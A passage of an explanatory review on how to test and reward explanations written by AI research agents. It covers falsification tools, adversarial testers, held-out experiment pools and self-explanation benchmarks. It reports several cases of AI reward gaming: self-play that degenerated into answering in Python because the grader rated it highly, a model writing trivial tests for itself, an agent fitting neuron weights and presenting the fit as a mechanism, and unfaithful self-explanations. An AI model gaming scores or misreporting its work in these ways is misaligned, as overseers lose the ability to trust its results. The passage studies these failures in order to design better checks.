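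The e-values seem to reduce false validations in practice. When the researchers instead combined p-values with Fisher's method, an older technique that assumes independent tests, the rate of false validations was between 17% and 31% on their three sets of hypotheses, compared with between 8% and 10% with e-values.

### What the relevance checker prevents

The statistical guarantee assumes that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test is also true. This assumption can't be verified arithmetically, and a test can violate it by detecting a real effect unrelated to the claim. The relevance checker is meant to catch such tests. Huang and colleagues measured what happened without it on two sets of hypotheses about gene regulation, one for interleukin-2 and one for interferon-gamma, another immune protein.

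| Hypotheses about | False ones validated, with checker | False ones validated, without | True ones validated, with checker | True ones validated, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 34.0% | 58.0% | 89.7% |
| Interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 30.0% | 59.1% | 71.7% |

Without the checker, POPPER also validated more true hypotheses, because irrelevant tests made it more likely to validate any hypothesis. It was about seven times as likely to validate a true hypothesis as a false one with the checker, but only about two and a half times as likely without it. On a third set, which covered several fields, removing the checker raised false validations only from 10.3% to 13.4%.

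The checker is somewhat lenient. It passed 85% of the proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human raters, three of the paper's authors, passed 77%. This may be partly because its instructions list strength of evidence, mechanistic connection and predictive value as criteria, which measure whether a test is on the subject more than whether it meets the assumption behind the guarantee.

The checker also receives only the plan. In one false validation, the design agent proposed to look at genetic variants near the gene RAB39A and at immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked at variants that affect RAB39A's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that may not make interleukin-2. It found a highly significant result that was irrelevant to the hypothesis. A language model classified 128 failed runs and attributed 35.9% of the failures to misread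 p-values and 17.2% to tests that the hypothesis didn't imply.

Even so, POPPER did about as well as nine computational biologists on a small sample of the same problems, and worked 9.7 times faster. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far out of date, so a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### POPPER is not the proposer's opponent

Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis rather than the proposer's claim. A small p-value is evidence against "ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2" and therefore supports the claim that it does. A careless test that finds an unrelated effect also counts in the claim's favour, which is why removing the checker raised the number of false validations.

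A test that finds nothing counts only a little against the hypothesis. Four tests in a row could each give a p-value of 1, and a fifth with a p-value of one in a million would still bring the combined score to 0.5⁴ × 500 = 31, enough for validation. POPPER never classifies a hypothesis as refuted, only as not validated. Karl Popper would have wanted to know whether any of the four results contradicted the theory.

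For the flattery explanation, POPPER's null hypothesis might be that stated opinions make no difference to the model's answers. Testing Wrong opinion would produce a tiny p-value, and POPPER could stop before reaching Pushback. It would validate the approval-seeking explanation in the same way. POPPER is therefore good at filtering out claims about relationships that don't exist, but poor at choosing between two explanations of the same real relationship.

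An adversary could use the same arithmetic with the hypotheses reversed. The null hypothesis would then be the proposer's prediction, for example that hiding the answer changes the rate of agreement by less than five percentage points. The total would measure the evidence against the explanation, and irrelevant tests would count against the explanation instead of for it. A relevance check would be just as necessary, but its purpose would be to protect the proposer.

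### Testing where rival explanations disagree

Another approach is to compare the explanation with its rivals and run the experiment on which their predictions differ most. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by its expected information, which is how much it should reduce uncertainty on average. For a yes-or-no test, each explanation gives a probability of "yes". The expected information is the entropy of the average probability minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, with both averages weighted by how likely each explanation is.

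Suppose opinion tracking and approval seeking are equally likely. The table adds a useless prediction, Even count, that the number of flattering replies in a large batch will be even. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Prediction | Probability if the model tracks opinions | Probability if it seeks approval | Overall chance of failure | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opinion | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.003 nats |
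| Hidden answer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.13 nats |
| Even count | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded a fixed amount for every failure would gain almost as much from Even count as from Hidden answer. Lindley's measure gives Even count no value because the outcome can't favour either explanation. It gives Wrong opinion very little value because both explanations lead to nearly the same prediction.

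The agent in *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps several competing causal models, which are sets of equations for how some quantities affect others. In each round, it chooses the experiment on which the models' predictions differ most and records each model's prediction before running the experiment. It then revises the models that predicted badly and drops any revision that no longer fits the earlier results.

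One test used 22 simulated worlds with made-up laws of physics. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agent scored 75.09% for how well it explained each world. When it ran random experiments instead of ones that could distinguish between its rival models, the score fell to 47.45%, and its error in predicting how objects moved grew almost 400-fold. A simpler agent that chose its own experiments but kept no rival models scored 51.64%, slightly better than the full agent with random experiments. Keeping one causal model instead of six lowered the full agent's score to 63.27%.

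These are large effects, but they come from simulations in which experiments are easy to run and there is a true law to find. Zhao and colleagues name noisy and costly real experiments as the next step. Their agent also did not favour any of its models. A proposer rewarded when its own explanation wins would have a reason to supply weak rivals, such as the idea that models flatter users at random. Someone else should therefore write the rivals, and an adversary is a natural candidate because it can be rewarded for finding an explanation that beats the proposer's.

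### Falsification before submission

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, tested something closer to an opponent. They mainly studied their own method, which keeps a record of an agent's hypotheses, evidence and open questions. As one baseline, they adapted POPPER to design and run experiments against the agent's current hypothesis before the agent submitted it, and to report to the agent which tests the hypothesis had passed.

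The experiments tested this with three language models on three benchmarks in which an agent has to discover a hidden law. The table compares a simple agent with and without falsification.

| Model | NewtonBench, laws recovered | ActiveSciBench-Chem, accurate laws | DiscoverPhysics, explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% → 53.7% | 64.2% → 75.3% | 0.300 → 0.358 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% → 44.2% | 87.7% → 70.4% | 0.539 → 0.503 |
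| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% → 66.5% | 69.1% → 67.9% | 0.409 → 0.370 |

Of the three models, the one weakest at chemistry improved on every benchmark with falsification. Results for the other two were mixed. The biggest change was a drop with Gemini-3.7-Flash, where the agent found an accurate law for 57 of the 81 chemical reactions instead of 71. On DiscoverPhysics, falsification reduced the error in predicted motion for all three models, even where the explanations got worse, but the reduction was very small for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

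False alarms may explain part of the loss in chemistry. The reaction rates in that benchmark include background effects of about 5% from temperature and acidity, which the correct law leaves out. A strict test could therefore fail a correct law and lead the agent to abandon it. False alarms can't explain the whole loss, because the researchers had warned Gemini-3.7-Flash about these effects.

Agents also don't always respond to a failure. The simple agent, running Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on NewtonBench, noticed that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway in 15.7% of runs. The agents in this study weren't trained, so the falsification results were only advisory. A reward that fell with each real failure would encourage agents to act on those results, but it would also make false alarms more harmful.

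### How an adversary can game its reward

An adversary that earns its reward from failures will look for them wherever they are easiest to produce, and the Brier score offers an easy place. Suppose the explanation leads to a probability p for some outcome whose true chance is q. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is noise, which no explanation could remove, and the second is the explanation's error. If the adversary's reward equals the proposer's penalty, the adversary can get 0.25 by choosing Even count, even though 0.5 is the best possible forecast. The formula therefore gives the adversary an incentive to choose coin flips, whereas it gives a proposer an incentive to choose certainties.

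This is the noisy TV problem of curious agents, which *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) confirmed by putting a television in a maze. The usual remedy, rewarding a drop in error, isn't fully reliable because, as *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) points out, noise alone can produce a large drop when an agent measures it from a single sample.

Because tests are noisy, an adversary can also find false failures by running many of them. If it privately tests 200 true consequences of an explanation, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a failure, it will find about ten false failures to submit. Rerunning each of these from scratch, and rewarding the adversary only for those that fail again, leaves about 0.5 false failures on average.

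An adversary can also pick tests that are irrelevant or outside the explanation's scope. It could disable the heads that carry the user's opinion, find that the model still praises the user's poetry, and count this as a failure, even though the proposer's explanation covered only agreement. Or it could write the test prompt in a language the model handles poorly, so that any prediction about agreement fails for reasons unrelated to flattery.

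In training, this kind of contest can deteriorate. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had one model both write and follow instructions, and rewarded the writing role when the following role did badly. In some runs the game degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". Often, the model answered most requests in Python code because the program that scored its answers rated such answers highly. Also rewarding both roles for clear instructions and useful answers let training continue more or less indefinitely.

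A third danger is that the adversary keeps exploiting one real weakness. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of a model that sets long multiplication problems and changes only the number of digits. Similarly, if an adversary found that flattery becomes unpredictable in very long conversations, it could keep requesting longer ones, and the proposer would learn nothing about Advice. Rewarding the adversary less for each further failure of the same kind would encourage it to search for other weaknesses.

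### Paying only for avoidable errors

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and an adversary to write tests that those programs would fail. Half of the adversary's reward depended on whether its tests were valid and half on whether they exposed errors. With the smallest model they used, the adversary scored 7.14 on a combined measure of test correctness and ability to catch faulty programs. It scored 3.94 when the reward depended only on exposing errors. When the reward depended only on validity, it drifted towards trivial tests.

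The tester also did better when it could read the program it was attacking, which supports letting an adversary read the explanation. But Wang and colleagues could check that each test was valid by running it on a program they knew to be correct, and nobody has a correct explanation of flattery to use in the same way.

A reference forecaster can partly replace it. This is a model that sees everything the interpreter sees except the explanation, and gives its own probability r for the outcome. The adversary then earns the explanation's Brier penalty minus the reference's penalty, for an expected reward of

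(p − q)² − (r − q)²

The noise term cancels out, leaving the proposer's baseline-relative score with its sign reversed, so the adversary gains only when the explanation makes the forecast worse.

| Test | Explanation's forecast p | Reference's forecast r | What happens | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even count | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either | 0 |
| Praise, outside the scope | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either | 0 |
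| Echo | 0.99 | 0.99 | Comes true | 0 |
| Pushback | 0.8 | 0.5 | Fails | +0.39 |
| Hidden answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | Comes true | −0.60 |

A similar idea has worked for training agents in simulated environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) describes an adversary that builds environments for two agents and is rewarded for the gap between their scores. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible environment, because both agents fail there. The agent trained against it learned more complex behaviour, and did better in unfamiliar environments, than agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for making them fail.

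The reward handles the praise test only if the interpreter recognises that the explanation makes no prediction there and uses the reference's forecast instead. The adversary still gains if it can word a test so that the interpreter sees a prediction the explanation doesn't make. Someone therefore has to check separately that the tested result follows from the explanation. The same check is needed before giving an explanation credit for a successful prediction.

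Using a separate reference that hasn't seen the measurement prevents the adversary from gaining points through private information. If the adversary supplied the reference forecast itself, it could measure some arbitrary detail in private, forecast it with certainty, and gain 0.25 because the explanation leaves that detail at 0.5. However, supplying the forecast would also make the adversary predict the answer to its own question, and Wang and colleagues found that their tester got much worse at writing tests when it no longer had to predict the correct output.

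Under this reward, when the explanation is good, the adversary would lose on every test where the explanation beats the reference, so its best choice is Echo, where it breaks even. The adversary should be able to decline to test instead, and the proposer's reward for good predictions should come from tests that somebody else chose. Those tests are necessary anyway, because a sample of deliberately difficult cases can't show how often an explanation is right.

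### When both models miss the same thing

A proposer and an adversary built on the same model will often miss the same things, such as requests for advice. This looks like collusion from the outside, but it can happen without any coordination between them.

Wang and colleagues note that a single model that writes both the program and the tests, and can see the program, can also learn to write trivial tests, because the reward for passing them makes up for the penalty for weak testing. This is closer to real collusion, and they trained two separate models with opposing rewards to avoid it.

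Separate models can still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their errors. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two models are each wrong on 8% of questions, a correlation of 0.56 means they are both wrong on nearly 5% of questions, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

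Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives 1.4 for these three. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much in their data. Pairs of leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, but it also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

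Mixing strong and weak models produced more independent errors. A leading model and a small open one had an average error correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But weak judges also cast wrong votes. On the same questions, a majority vote of the three strongest models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of eleven. A weak adversary does less damage, because a bad suggestion wastes one test but doesn't override the other models' suggestions. Adding a few small or old models to the search for failures may therefore be worthwhile, although Hossain and colleagues studied judges, not models that design experiments.

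Tests that no model suggests could come from human reviewers or from experiments that other scientists have already run for their own reasons. If one of those scientists had studied how models answer requests for advice, an experiment drawn from that past work could test Advice even though neither the proposer nor the adversary had thought of it.

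## Drawing tests from a held-out pool of experiments

A held-out pool is a set of experiments and outcomes assembled in advance and kept from the proposer. A program draws the tests from it, so nobody picks them with a particular explanation in mind. For the flattery example, the pool might hold 200 comparisons from past studies of how language models treat their users. These might compare answers with and without a stated opinion, a confident user with a hesitant one, or a request for advice with a factual question. The agent submits its explanation, an interpreter turns it into a probability for each comparison drawn, and a program scores those probabilities against the recorded outcomes.

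The agent can't steer this draw towards Echo, a reviewer can't return to a favourite question, and an adversary can't search for noise. A pool also lets people compare explanations, because every explanation can be scored on the same tests. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are comparable only on the same set of situations, and this applies to each of the other three answers because every explanation gets its own tests.

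Using the same tests for both explanations also measures the difference between them more precisely. Suppose opinion tracking is right on 74 of 100 comparisons and approval seeking on 66. If each were tested on its own random set of 100, equally good explanations would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 11% of the time. If both were tested on the same 100 and disagreed on only 20, opinion tracking would be right on 14 of those. Equally good explanations would produce a split at least that uneven in its favor about 6% of the time, because the 80 comparisons on which they agree no longer add noise.

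### Why protein scientists started CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have long wanted to predict the shape from the chain. By the early 1990s several groups had published methods that seemed to do this well, but the groups had mostly tested these methods on proteins whose shapes they could look up. That made it easy to adjust a method, knowingly or not, until it gave the right answer. In 1994 the computational biologist John Moult and his colleagues started a contest, now called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), to test the methods when nobody could look up the answer.

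CASP takes place every two years. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they expect to solve soon or have solved but not yet published. Entrants receive the proteins' amino-acid sequences and submit predicted structures before the real ones become public, and independent assessors score the predictions. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100. Other scientists could take this result seriously at once, partly because DeepMind had no part in choosing the proteins.

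Entrants in CASP submit a protein's predicted shape, which a program can compare directly with the measured one, so AlphaFold 2 could win without explaining why a chain folds as it does. When the entry is an explanation in words, someone has to work out what it implies for each experiment in the pool before it can be scored.

### MechHypoBench

Xie and colleagues designed their benchmark, MechHypoBench, for explanations in words. They needed data that looked real but came from a mechanism they knew, so they took a mechanism from a published paper, wrote it as a set of equations, and paired it with an unrelated scientific dataset. The dataset supplied the conditions, and the equations supplied the outcome under each condition, with some noise added.

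In their chemistry example, the conditions are the concentration of a reactant, the state of the catalyst's surface, how the chemist pretreated the catalyst, and the stage of the reaction. The outcome is how selectively the reaction makes the desired product. The agent sees some of the data, with the variables renamed so that it can't recall the paper, and writes an explanation. The hidden data contain pairs of experiments that differ in exactly one condition, and the interpreter has to predict whether the outcome rises, falls or stays the same. The benchmark has 300 such tasks, based on 244 papers and 150 datasets.

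The two scores are agreement, the share of comparisons where the interpreter gives the highest probability to the correct direction, and the average logarithmic penalty, for which lower is better.

| What the interpreter read | Agreement, easy | Agreement, hard | Penalty, easy | Penalty, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% | 0.165 | 0.133 |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% | 0.458 | 0.538 |
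| Explanation by the best agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.6% | 49.3% | 0.925 | 1.385 |
| Explanation by AI-Scientist-v2 | 59.2% | 43.8% | 1.031 | 1.448 |
| A mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% | 2.916 | 3.146 |
| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.8% | 1.935 | 2.002 |

The agents in this table worked without an added library of scientific skills, which made little difference to the best agent. The first two rows show that the interpreter gets most of the comparisons right when it reads a correct explanation in ordinary words, so the agents' lower scores are mostly due to their explanations.

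On the hard tasks, the mismatched hypothesis, which was text that didn't belong to the task, had an agreement of 39.9%. Five of the six combinations of language model and agent software that Xie and colleagues tested without skills had lower agreement, from 28.7% to 34.0%. But the mismatched text had a much worse penalty, at 3.146 compared with about 1.9 to 2.2 for those five.

The likely reason is that a mismatched hypothesis is still a definite one. An interpreter with nothing to read probably tends to answer "no change", which is seldom correct in this benchmark. Someone else's mechanism leads it to bet on a rise or a fall, and such bets are sometimes right by luck. But the interpreter is just as confident when it is wrong. If it put 98% on one direction and 1% on each of the others, and was right 38% of the time, its average penalty would be

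0.38 × (−ln 0.98) + 0.62 × (−ln 0.01) = 2.86

which is close to the 2.916 for mismatched text on the easy tasks. Agreement, like any hit rate, ignores this overconfidence. An agent rewarded for agreement alone could therefore gain by writing bold explanations on weak evidence.

A forecaster who always gave each of the three directions a probability of one third would have a penalty of ln 3, or about 1.10. Every agent did worse than that on the hard tasks, and only the two in the table did better on the easy ones. Part of the shortfall comes from missing explanations, which were scored as empty ones. The agent configurations produced valid explanations for between 214 and 289 of the 300 tasks. An empty explanation is a weak baseline here, because a forecaster can beat it by giving all three directions equal probabilities.

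Another baseline is a simple rule that looks at each factor separately and ignores how the factors interact. Xie and colleagues sorted the tasks by how well this rule performed. On easy tasks, it made one to three errors in ten comparisons, so it was right 70 to 90% of the time, more often than the best agent. They defined hard tasks as those where the rule made at least six errors in ten.

AutoDiscovery, the system that searches for surprising results, took about 112 model calls per task, so the researchers ran it on only 40 tasks. It reached 27.5% agreement on the easy tasks and 27.1% on the hard ones. On the same 40 tasks, an ordinary coding agent with the same language model reached 47.1% and 35.8%. This fits the earlier worry that a reward for surprise gives an agent no reason to have a good explanation. But with only 20 tasks at each level, the size of the gap is uncertain. The same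 coding agent scored 64.6% and 49.3% on the full set of tasks, which is 17.5 and 13.5 points higher than on these 40.

### Explaining to a novice, or submitting a program

An older benchmark, *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025), puts a second agent in the interpreter's place. It has ten simulated worlds, including a population of falcons, a spreading disease, and dugongs (sea mammals) whose length depends on their age. A "scientist" agent experiments in one world and writes an explanation for a "novice" agent, which has to predict new outcomes without having seen any of the experiments.

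The researchers limit the length of the explanation. Without a limit, the scientist could pass on a long table of measurements, and the novice could predict well without either of them understanding anything. They also subtract the error of a forecaster who always gives the average outcome for that world, so a score of zero means the explanation helped the novice no more than knowing the average would have.

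The novice's error depends on how well the scientist experimented, how well it wrote, how well the novice read, and what the novice already knew about dugongs. Gandhi and colleagues ran each agent five times in each world, which is not many for a measure with so many sources of variation. MechHypoBench keeps one of these sources constant by using the same interpreter throughout, at its least random setting.

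Two other benchmarks avoid the interpreter by asking agents for code or formulas. In EurekaBench, Geng and colleagues ask each agent for a written mechanism and code that implements it, then run the code on held-out data. In *SciGame*, agents submit formulas along with their written explanations. The prediction score is then exact, but it no longer tests the written explanation, which can be wrong even when the code or formula fits the data.

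Geng and colleagues also check each mechanism against basic assumptions of the field. Even GPT 6 Astra, which nearly matched human scientists on prediction, failed this check on 10 of the 26 problems, and the other six models failed it on 15 to 17. The mechanisms found by human scientists never failed. The experts who reviewed the agents' work on a foraging problem found that one agent had adjusted the strength of some connections between neurons until the output matched, then presented the result as a mechanism.

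Written explanations can also look good when the formula predicts poorly. In one of *SciGame*'s hardest settings, agents chose their own experiments to discover altered versions of laws from recent papers. A language-model judge gave GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations 0.815 out of 1, but the agent's formulas scored 0.060 out of 1 on hidden inputs, and it recovered the exact law in 1.4% of runs. If an agent's reward came from the judge, training would do little to correct this mismatch.

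### When the thing to explain is an AI model

Testing an explanation of a language model's behaviour can be as simple as editing a prompt and running the model again. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used this method to test the explanations that models give for their own answers. They call an explanation counterfactually simulatable if it lets people predict how the model will answer other, related questions.

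In one of their examples, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It said yes and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this sensible explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

Chen and colleagues measure two things. Precision is the share of related questions on which the model's answer matches what a reader would infer from the explanation. It covers only questions that the explanation settles. If a model explains that omnivores can eat meat, a reader can't tell what it will say about whether pigs can use chopsticks, so that question doesn't count. Generality measures how varied the counted questions are. It is

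1 − (average similarity between two questions that the explanation settles)

where the similarity might depend, for example, on how many words the questions share.

Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. It did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanation, so training a model to please human readers might not improve it. Precision did detect bad explanations, falling from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen.

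Scoring explanations by precision alone rewards caution. Suppose the pool holds 100 prompt edits, each of which may or may not change the model's behaviour, and a reader without an explanation would predict half of the outcomes correctly.

| Explanation | Edits it settles | Right on those | Precision | Right on all 100, guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model tracks the opinion stated in the prompt | 60 | 48 | 80% | 68 |
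| The model agrees when a user writes "I'm sure it's B" | 5 | 5 | 100% | 52.5 |

In these invented numbers, the narrow explanation has the highest precision but is of little use. The last column corrects for this by scoring every item in the pool, using the baseline's answer wherever the explanation makes no prediction.

In Chen and colleagues' method, a language model writes the test questions after reading the explanation, so that they are relevant to it. The proposer therefore influences the questions through what it writes, although it doesn't pick them. Coverage, or how much an explanation commits to, corrects for this influence better than generality does, because five very different questions can score as high on generality as sixty. Measuring coverage requires a set of questions that doesn't depend on the explanation, which a pool provides.

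An explanation can even score well on both precision and generality while telling readers almost nothing. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer texts in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They broke each explanation into separate points and checked how many appeared in the model's output for a new input. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 and generality about 0.5 for news summaries, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 and 0.20 to 0.26 for medical suggestions.

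Medical advice does depend more on the details of the case. But one of their example explanations for a news summary is that the summary should include the key event. That applies to almost any article, and almost any competent summary does it, so a reader would have expected it without the explanation. The explanation is therefore equivalent to Echo, which only a comparison with a baseline can reveal.

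Later studies therefore usually have someone predict the model's answers both with and without the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that the benefit depends on the reader. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy in predicting another model's answers by 30 to 32 percentage points on average, but a stronger model's by only 15 to 16. The stronger model could often predict the answers without an explanation.

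The choice of questions mattered too. Hong and Roth changed the original questions in several ways, for example by replacing "all" with "some", or a word with a near-synonym. Replacing words usually made explanations look most useful to the weaker reader, while changing quantities was among the changes that made them look most useful to the stronger one. Whoever picks the question style and the reader can therefore change how useful the same explanations appear, even if neither choice depends on any particular explanation.

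*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model acting as the reader can bypass the explanation and answer from its own knowledge. A correct answer reached that way is not evidence about the explanation.

### A pool of prompt edits

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a large pool for this kind of question. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and looks for odd behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

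In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function that produces random numbers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't treat them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

Each investigation costs about one or two dollars and yields up to four test items, each a claim that a certain edit changes a certain behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The pool leaves out claims with results in between, which removes most of the items that chance could have decided.

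The false claims in this pool make it hard for an empty explanation to score well. Each describes an edit that the investigating agent thought promising enough to try, so a reader can't reject it on common sense alone. Karvonen and colleagues used the pool to test three tools for reading a model's internal activity. None of the tools helped a strong language model predict the results better than it could from the conversation alone. All three had done well in earlier tests, but in those tests researchers had planted a hidden behaviour for the tool to find, whereas the behaviour in this pool occurred naturally.

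### Training on the score

Several groups have trained models with rewards of this kind. All worked on explanations of a model's behaviour, where tests take few resources to run, and none used a pool of laboratory experiments.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when its written reasoning let a second model predict its answer to a changed question. In the main setting, the prompt contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and the changed question omitted it. This rewarded the model for saying that the cue had made a difference when it had, and for not mentioning an influence that wasn't there.

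The score Hase and Potts chose is suited to a lopsided pool. The cues used in training changed the model's answer about 35% of the time, and a separate set used only for testing did so 16% of the time. A forecaster who always predicted no change would therefore be right about 65% of the time on the first set and 84% on the second. Instead of accuracy, Hase and Potts used the square root of the product of two rates, the share of real influences detected and the share of non-influences correctly dismissed. A forecaster who always predicts no change scores zero on this measure because they detect no influences.

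Training raised this score by about 35 points. In a second setting, another language model wrote a wide range of related questions, and the researchers kept only those on which the two models disagreed about the correct answer. This removed questions that the second model could predict by answering them itself. The gain there was only 2 points. The model had learned to report the kind of influence in its training pool, and this did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for it.

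In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) first tried the idea on a problem with exact answers. They taught a model to imitate flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own bias, and then used the logarithmic score again to reward it for stating a bias that gave a high probability to the flips it had produced. On ten coins kept out of this training, the fit between the stated bias and the model's own flips (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as good as when the researchers supplied the true biases of the other coins.

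They then had a model state a rule for which requests it refuses, and rewarded it when the rule matched its behaviour. To evaluate this, a second model predicted the first model's behaviour on 400 new borderline requests, with and without the rule. Before training, the rule made the predictions slightly worse, but after training it removed 81% of the errors the second model made without it.

In early attempts, the model often just said that it follows the principle "be safe" in every situation. That rule is hard to contradict and doesn't specify which requests the model will refuse. Pres and colleagues therefore asked the model to state what it would refuse, what it would answer and under which conditions. They also had several judges with conflicting ethical outlooks apply each rule, because the judges would reach different verdicts if the rule was vague.

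Even so, the method struggled with a second model, Qwen3-8B, which refuses very little. If the model complies with every request in the pool, a vague rule and an exact one score the same, because the pool contains no refusals to distinguish them. The flattery pool likewise needs cases where the model doesn't flatter, or the explanation "it always flatters" will look excellent.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests every explanation in two directions. It trains a model to explain why a reward model, which scores answers during the training of other models, scores one answer above another. Suppose the explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to answers with concrete examples. A program then adds examples to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes them from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Explanations that pass both tests count as better supported,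 and the results determine which explanations training encourages. The procedure is always the same, so the proposer can affect the test only through its explanation.

### Who fills the pool

With a held-out pool, the people who build the pool choose the tests instead of the proposer. Their choices affect every explanation, which is better than choosing a test to suit one explanation, but they can still favour some kinds of explanation over others.

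The simplest mistake is to include too many easy items. Suppose 80% of the items in the flattery pool are so easy that any forecaster is right 99% of the time, and a forecaster without an explanation is right half the time on the rest. An empty explanation then scores about 89%, and a good explanation that is right on 80% of the difficult items scores about 95%. These scores look nearly equal, although the difference on the difficult items is 80% against 50%. Scoring against a baseline, or removing the easy items in advance, makes that difference visible.

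A pool made from published experiments would also be biased toward effects, because scientists are more likely to publish an effect than the absence of one, as Oostrom found with drug trials. An explanation that predicts an effect everywhere would do well on such a pool. MechHypoBench may have a similar bias, if the interpreter with nothing to read did answer "no change" and was right only 17% of the time.

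Builders also make plain errors. Ten reviewers with scientific backgrounds checked the tasks in MechHypoBench, which led Xie and colleagues to rebuild 17 mechanisms that made too little scientific sense. And builders can't include what they haven't thought of. Geng and colleagues score insight using 306 questions they prepared with experts, and acknowledge that an agent would get no credit for a real discovery that answers none of those questions.

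### Leaks

A pool works only while its outcomes stay hidden, and language models have read much of what scientists have published. *SciGame* suggests how much this can matter. In one condition, agents had to state a law without seeing any data. GPT-5.6 Sol's formulas scored as follows on hidden inputs, where 1 is perfect.

| Laws | Score without data | Score after choosing its own experiments |
|---|---|---|
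| Classical laws | 0.656 | 0.996 |
| Laws from papers published between April and September 2026 | 0.302 | 0.925 |
| The same recent laws, altered by the researchers | 0.087 | 0.792 |

A model could get about two thirds of the possible score on classical laws from memory and guesswork. Using papers that appeared after its training data ended reduced that share, but not to zero, perhaps because new laws often resemble old ones. This method also relies on what AI companies report about when their training data ends. Altering the laws almost eliminated that share, but this is possible only in simulations.

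Agents can benefit from knowing the questions even if they don't know the answers. Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance for two problems. The part of its overall score that came from insight rose by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other. Scores from before and after such a leak therefore aren't comparable, although the leak doesn't make the resulting insights worthless.

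Training also leaks information about the pool, but more slowly. An agent that is rewarded thousands of times on items from the same pool gradually learns which results are common in it, even if it never sees an item. It might learn that most comparisons show a rise, or that studies of flattery usually involve multiple-choice questions, and write explanations to match. Trainers can limit this by keeping a second pool for occasional checks and by replacing items regularly. CASP gets new proteins for every round, but it needs only one set every two years, while a training run might use that many items in minutes.

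### Explanations that the pool can't reach

The most interesting consequence of a new explanation is often one that nobody has tested. When an agent first proposes that a few components inside a model carry the user's opinion, nobody will have disabled those components in a past study, so Removed heads won't be in the pool. Even if the agent identifies this as the best test of its idea, it has no way to request it.

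Even when the pool contains good tests, a random draw may miss them. Suppose 5 of its 100 comparisons can distinguish opinion tracking from approval seeking. A random draw of ten will include none of the five 58% of the time, whereas an adversary or a well-informed reviewer would choose them deliberately. Scoring every explanation on the whole pool solves this when the outcomes are already on record, because it requires only the interpreter's time. However, it also makes the pool's contents leak faster.

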